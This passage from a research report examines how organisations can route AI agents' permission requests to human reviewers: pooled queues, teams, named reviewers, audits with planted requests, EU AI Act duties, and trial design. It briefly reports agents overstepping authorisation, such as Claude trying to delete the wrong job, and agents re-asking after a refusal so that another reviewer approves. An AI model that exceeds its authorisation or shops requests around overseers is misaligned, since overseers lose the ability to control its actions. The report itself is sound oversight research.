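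In another part of the permission study, participants wrote rules in advance about what the agent could do. When the rules referred an overreaching action back to them, they approved it 67% of the time. The rules had already dealt with other actions, so the remaining ones may have been the hardest to judge, or the ones people minded least. Similarly, if a pool receives only the requests an orchestrator could not settle, its overseers might approve bad requests more often than developers do, simply because the easy ones never reach them.

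Some bad requests may be hard for anyone to spot. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check let through 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of them. If the testers and the automated check had missed commands independently, the testers would have refused about 16. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a person is least useful on the requests that the software misses.

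Even an attentive overseer may not know what the agent's user wanted. Anthropic tested its automated check on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far, and the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. In one past incident, a user told Claude to "cancel my job", and Claude tried to delete the job with the most similar name. A pooled overseer would have to find out whether that was the right job, which the user would know at once.

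In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check the work of an agent that operates a computer. They found that users' standards for a correct result are subjective and can change. An overseer who regularly handles the same agents could learn what those agents' users expect, but overseers in a large pool have less chance to do so.

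Pooling might also give a bad request more chances to succeed. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way forward after a refusal. If the agent asks to do the same thing by different means, a pool will probably send the new request to someone else, who may not know that a colleague has already refused the first one. The same can happen in a group channel where one approval is enough. A single overseer who saw both requests would be more likely to recognise the second as a repeat, and so would a pooled overseer if the software showed the earlier refusal.

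Overseers in a pool could therefore approve more bad requests even if they work just as hard as other overseers. Researchers who found more bad approvals in a pool would still have to rule out missing knowledge and repeated attempts as causes before concluding that the overseers made less effort.

### A verdict on each premise

| Premise | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in a pool regards waiting requests as their own | Supported | Dedicated queues increased ownership in experiments, but this matters little if requests hardly wait. |
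| Effort is largely the overseer's choice | Plausible | Users scrutinise plans more than commands, but fatigue and uninformative prompts limit their choice. |
| Weak effort is hard to detect | Supported | Rare bad requests make audits unreliable, but this is also true of dedicated queues. |
| Overseers in a pool make less effort | Untested | Studies of other work measured speed, and their results conflict. |
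| Less effort leads to more bad approvals | Plausible | People caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, but effort cannot replace missing information. |

Only the untested premise links pooling to a change in how overseers behave during a review. The other four could all be true even if overseers took the same care with either kind of queue.

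## Call-centre teams and other ways to share work while keeping it assigned

An organisation can divide its staff into teams, make each team responsible for certain customers or AI agents, and let the members of each team share a queue. This is a middle option between one pool for everyone and a separate queue for each person. Jouini, Dallery and Nait-Abdallah (2008), in *Analysis of the Impact of Team-Based Organizations in Call Center Management*, examined this arrangement with a French telephone company.

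### Customer portfolios

The company originally let any worker take any call. In the new arrangement, managers group customers into *portfolios*, and calls from a portfolio always go to the same team. Every portfolio produces the same mix of calls, and every team is equally able to answer them, so the new arrangement cannot help by matching callers with experts.

Jouini and colleagues expect workers to answer faster and give better answers when a call centre splits its large pool into small teams, because small teams are easier to manage and compete with each other. The drawback is that a worker in one team can be idle while a caller waits for another team. In their queueing models, teams can do better than the pool for some reasonable values of the gain from better work and the loss from idle time.

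The standard formula for queues with several servers shows how much team size matters. Suppose 40 reviewers each take ten minutes per request at 80% load. The last column of the table shows how much less time reviewers in teams would have to spend on each request to match the single pool's total time, including the wait.

| Team size | Number of teams | Average wait | Cut in service time that makes up for the split |
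|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 9 seconds | none |
| 20 | 2 | 38 seconds | 3% |
| 10 | 4 | 2.0 minutes | 8% |
| 5 | 8 | 5.5 minutes | 16% |
| 2 | 20 | 17.8 minutes | 30% |
| 1 | 40 | 40 minutes | 44% |

Teams of ten therefore lose little. At 95% load, the average wait is 16.5 minutes with teams of ten and 3.3 minutes with a single pool, but cutting the time each task takes by about 8% would still make up the difference, because faster work greatly shortens a long line.

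Nobody knows whether teams of ten would work 8% faster than a pool of 40. The supermarket study compared only one cashier with two. In the shouting experiment by Latané and colleagues, most of the drop in effort came with the first partner. If loafing in queues follows the same pattern, a team of ten would loaf almost as much as a pool of 40. The gain would then have to come from something else, such as a team leader who knows everyone's work.

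Jouini and colleagues calculated the loss from splitting the pool and how much speed and quality would have to improve to offset it. They assumed this improvement and did not show that accountability or better management produced it. How overseers gain any extra speed also matters. If reviewers saved 8% of their time by reading less, requests would move as fast as in the pool, but they could approve more bad ones.

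Competition between teams could also cause problems. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* describes a field experiment with more than 80 workers who made over 6,500 calls to donors. Paying workers based on their relative performance made them more productive than a fixed wage did, but also led to considerable cheating and sabotage of co-workers. The workers competed as individuals, and teams might behave differently, but a team has little reason to help an overloaded rival.

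### Calls that any team can take

Jouini and colleagues also find that the team arrangement is even more efficient when there is a second stream of calls that belong to no portfolio.

For example, suppose the 40 reviewers work in teams of ten, a fifth of the requests can go to any team, and reviewers take these flexible requests only when none of their team's own are waiting. Even if the software divides the flexible requests evenly among the teams in advance, a team's own requests wait an average of 1.1 minutes instead of 2.0. The flexible requests wait an average of 5.7 minutes, so the overall average is still 2.0.

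The saving comes from sending each flexible request to whichever team has someone free, rather than dividing these requests among the teams in advance. No reviewer then sits idle while a flexible request is waiting. The teams get part of the benefit of pooling and keep their own customers.

### How little call centres have measured

Call centres would be a natural place to compare pools with teams, because they log every call and can route calls however they like. As far as we know, nobody has published such a comparison with field data. Aksin, Armony and Mehrotra noted in their 2007 literature review, *The Modern Call Center*, that operations researchers had only recently begun to include workers' psychology in their models, although behavioural scientists had studied it extensively.

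Experiments in call centres have mostly changed pay or monitoring, not who shared a queue. They help predict how reviewers would respond to incentives and audits, but they do not show whether people answer more carefully when a call belongs to their team.

### A named reviewer with a time limit

An organisation can give every waiting request an owner by assigning it to a named reviewer when it arrives, and transferring it to someone else if the reviewer has not opened it within a set time. Naming a reviewer addresses diffusion of responsibility, and it made code reviews at Meta faster. The time limit restricts how long the agent waits for someone who is ill, in a meeting or busy with a long request.

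The time limit for transfers should not be too short. With random assignment at 80% load, 44% of requests would still be waiting after half an hour and 24% after an hour, not counting the effect of the transfers themselves. If the software transferred all of these, reviewers would have less reason to treat a waiting request as theirs. Assigning requests to people with short lines would make transfers rarer.

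Software companies have had mixed results from considering workload when they assign code reviewers. Rigby and colleagues report that Microsoft reduced review times by 14% to 21%, depending on the project, when it favoured reviewers with fewer open reviews. Ericsson evaluated a similar system on 47 changes, found that it reduced neither lead time nor workload, and did not adopt it. Meta's trial did not speed up reviews either. The right reviewer is often the person who knows the code, and that person may be busy. Help requests that any trained reviewer can answer should be easier to balance.

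A time limit can also reward delay. A reviewer who doesn't want a request can wait until it moves to a colleague, much as a slow reviewer under first-free routing leaves more of the queue to others. To remove this incentive, the organisation could give the reviewer another request for each one that expires. It could also keep a record of expired requests, although reviewers might then open a request just to keep it from expiring.

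Assigning a request on arrival affects who owns it only while it waits, so any effect on the care taken during the review would have to carry over from the wait. Meta's trial did not measure whether this happens.

### Small teams that share only some requests

For overseers, a portfolio could be a group of AI agents working on the same project. A team of five to ten reviewers would answer all of that group's requests and learn what its users expect. Each reviewer would also see more of the consequences of earlier approvals. In a team of five, an agent's next request would reach the same reviewer about one time in five, compared with one in 40 in the full pool.

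Small teams also make it easier to see who is working, which helped curb stalling among Chan's physicians. Five remote workers would lack this advantage unless the software showed them what the others were doing.

When everyone in the responsible team is busy, it makes sense to let requests that require little background overflow to other teams. Any trained reviewer can confirm that a folder contains only temporary files, but a request to change a customer's contract may depend on what the team agreed last week. If the software sends the contract request to another team, even a diligent reviewer there may know too little to see what is wrong with it.

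Overflow has the same weakness as a time limit, because a team that works slowly can pass more of its requests to others. The problem is easier to deal with under overflow, since a manager can compare how many requests each team passes on with how many it receives.

### Showing people their own workload

Song and colleagues' online experiments suggest that people with dedicated queues work faster partly because they know their workload better. If so, an organisation could keep its shared queue and show each reviewer their expected share of it.

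This takes almost no effort, but it addresses slowness, not carelessness. A reviewer who sees a long list may decide on less evidence, and anyone who wants to avoid work learns when slowing down would spare them the most of it, as in Rosokha and Wei's game.

A visible workload doesn't always make people faster either. According to Rigby and colleagues, Baysal and others found that reviews in WebKit, an open-source web browser software project, took longer when reviewers had more of them waiting. Some of the added time must have been spent in the queue. Active reviewers also responded faster than less active ones, so the people with the longest lists were not necessarily the slowest.

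### Sending follow-up requests back

When an agent asks again after a refusal, or asks about the next step of a task that someone has already approved, the software can send the request to the same reviewer. That person knows what happened before and will have to deal with the results of the earlier answer. This makes up for two weaknesses that a pool has however hard its reviewers work. A new reviewer may lack the background, and an agent can repeat a request until someone gives a different answer.

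The agent may have to wait, though. At 80% load, the reviewer it needs is busy about 80% of the time and takes another ten minutes, on average, to finish the current task. Even if the follow-up goes to the front of that reviewer's line, it waits about eight minutes on average, compared with nine seconds in the pool of 40. If the reviewer has gone home, it waits until morning or goes to a colleague anyway.

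An organisation could limit the delay by sending requests back to the same reviewer only when continuity matters most, such as when a request resembles one that reviewer has refused. The rest could go to whoever is free. Seeing the earlier answers would give that person most of the missing background, though not the same stake in the earlier decision.

An agent that asks for help 30 times in an afternoon would also send all 30 requests to one person. That reviewer would tire while others had little to do, so a team may need to let reviewers hand an agent to someone else after a set number of requests.

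### Audits and feedback

Unlike these arrangements, audits can make reviewers expect to justify their answers. Research on accountability suggests this is particularly likely if reviewers know about the audits in advance and have to explain how they reached a decision.

Planted requests make audits far more efficient. For the overseer who misses 86% of bad requests, planting two gives a 98% chance of finding a wrong approval, a better chance than re-examining 345 ordinary decisions would give. The organisation has to write convincing tests, keep changing them, and make sure the agent cannot carry out a planted request that a reviewer approves.

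People differ in how they respond to monitoring. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) experimentally varied how closely a company monitored its call-centre employees. A significant fraction behaved as "rational cheaters", who shirk when they gain more from it than they expect to lose. Many others did not respond to the change. More audits would presumably do little for reviewers who already try hard or whose mistakes come from missing information.

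Monitoring one part of a job can also make people neglect another. In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, researchers hired students to identify euro coins and checked some of their work. Checking improved the quality of their work only when the penalties for mistakes were harsh, but it made the students substantially less punctual whatever the penalties. Reviewers whose managers audit only their approvals might take longer to answer, or refuse doubtful requests without looking into them.

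Feedback can help people improve as well as deter them from shirking. *Closing the Productivity Gap* (Song, Tucker and colleagues, 2018) compared two emergency departments that both shared advice on working more efficiently. Both initially told physicians privately how their productivity compared with their colleagues'. One then began to publish the comparison, so everyone could see who the top performers were.

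Physicians in that department became 10.9% more productive relative to the other department, as measured by how quickly they processed patients. The estimated gain was about 22 minutes per patient. The differences between physicians also shrank, because the lowest-ranked improved most. The researchers found no loss of service quality and no sign that more physicians left.

An earlier version, *Public Relative Performance Feedback in Complex Service Systems*, put the improvement at 8.6%. The *Online Supplement to “Closing the Productivity Gap”* (2017) reports estimates from several other methods, most of them between 8% and 10%. The extra gain among the lowest-ranked physicians is less certain. It was about 8% and statistically significant for the bottom two, but smaller and no longer significant when the researchers counted the bottom four or five. Low ranks also partly reflect bad luck,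 so some of these physicians would probably have improved anyway.

The comparison involves only two departments, one of which changed, so anything else that sped up that department at the same time could have affected the result. But Song and colleagues' explanation is plausible. Physicians had already received the advice, and the published ranking showed them whether the colleagues who gave it were fast. If this is right, physicians sped up mainly because they learned whom to copy, and less because of shame.

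Overseers could learn from each other in the same way, but an organisation would have to rank them on the bad requests they catch, which would be much less reliable than ranking physicians on speed. A physician treats many patients, and each one adds to the measure of speed. If overseers each receive 20 planted requests, then about a quarter of the time one who normally catches 80% will catch at least as many as one who normally catches 90%, so colleagues could easily copy the wrong person. Ranking overseers by speed would be more precise, but it would encourage them to approve requests unread.

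Rankings can also damage cooperation. IESE's *Feedback matters* (2020) describes a laboratory experiment with 112 students and 28 managers in which rankings led to destructive competition, while feedback about individuals or the whole group encouraged cooperation. It may be safer to tell each reviewer privately which planted requests they missed, and to ask those who caught a difficult one to show the others how they did it.

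### What EU law requires of people assigned to oversight

Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the postponement of the rules for high-risk systems, which covers this requirement.

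The article doesn't require each decision to have a named reviewer while it waits. Article 26(3) also lets organisations decide how to organise their staff to carry out the oversight measures that the system's provider has specified. A pool of trained people with the power to refuse a request therefore seems to meet the requirement as well as dedicated queues do.

The conditions could still rule out some badly designed pools. A reviewer seems to have little authority if an agent can ignore a refusal and get approval from the next person in the channel. A reviewer who has ten seconds per request and no access to the relevant files arguably lacks the necessary support. These are interpretations, and the article does not explicitly address either case.

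Article 26(6) requires organisations to keep the automatically generated system logs under their control for at least six months. If these logs record who approved a request, they could help auditors trace the approval when the harm it caused is discovered months later.

### A trial that could settle the question

An organisation could test whether pooling makes its reviewers less careful by randomly sending some requests to a pooled queue and assigning others to a named reviewer on arrival. It would insert known bad requests into both groups and compare how many the reviewers caught in each.

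Everything else should be the same in both groups, or *arms*, of the trial, including reviewers' pay, audits and information about how much work is waiting. Otherwise, as with the California reform, nobody could tell which change mattered. The inserted requests should come from one set, divided between the arms at random, and should look like ordinary requests. Requests must also wait long enough for ownership to matter, so we would learn little from the trial about a service that answers within seconds.

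The number of inserted requests depends on how large a difference the organisation wants to detect. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares that reviewers catch in the two arms, and p̄ the average of the two. The number required in each arm is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 sets the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist at 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of finding one that does. To detect a fall from 90% to 85%:

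n = [1.96 × √0.21875 + 0.842 × √0.2175]² / 0.05² = 1.714 / 0.0025 ≈ 686

This number is enough if every reviewer handles both kinds of request, because differences between reviewers then affect both arms equally. But reviewers may carry careful habits from one kind to the other, as Song and colleagues' participants carried over their speed, and the trial could then miss a real effect.

To avoid this, the organisation can assign each reviewer to one arm for the whole trial. It then needs more inserted requests, because 50 answers from one person tell us less than 50 answers from different people. If the correlation between answers from the same reviewer is 0.05 and each reviewer sees 50 inserted requests, the number rises by a factor of

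1 + (50 − 1) × 0.05 = 3.45

Each arm then needs 686 × 3.45 ≈ 2,370 inserted requests and 48 reviewers. Few organisations have 96 people answering help requests, so several might have to run the trial together. The 48 people in the pooled arm should also be split into several pools, because members of the same pool could influence one another and a single pool would leave the trial with only one to observe.

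A reviewer who handles 4.8 requests an hour answers about 38 in an eight-hour day. If one request in 100 is a test, the trial would take 130 working days to show each reviewer 50 tests. If one in 20 is a test, it would take 26 days, but reviewers may start to look out for tests and catch more bad requests than they normally would.

The organisation should also have experts re-examine a random sample of refusals and approvals of ordinary requests. If reviewers in the named arm catch more bad requests but also refuse more good ones, they may just be stricter. To detect a rise in needless refusals from 2% to 4%, each arm needs about 1,140 good requests, or more if reviewers stay in one arm. Good requests are easy to find in ordinary traffic, but experts need time to check them.

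If such a trial found no difference, pooling could still have a small effect. If reviewers' catch rate fell from 90% to 88%, detecting the change would take about 3,840 inserted requests per arm, even before allowing for the correlation. The number needed also depends on the starting rate. If reviewers catch only half of the bad requests, detecting a fall of five percentage points would take about 1,565 per arm.

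A larger trial could also vary whether reviewers expect an audit. If reviewers in a pool are less careful only when nobody checks their answers, an organisation could keep its pool and audit it. Detecting a change in the pooling effect due to audits would take about four times as many inserted requests as detecting a pooling effect of the same size.
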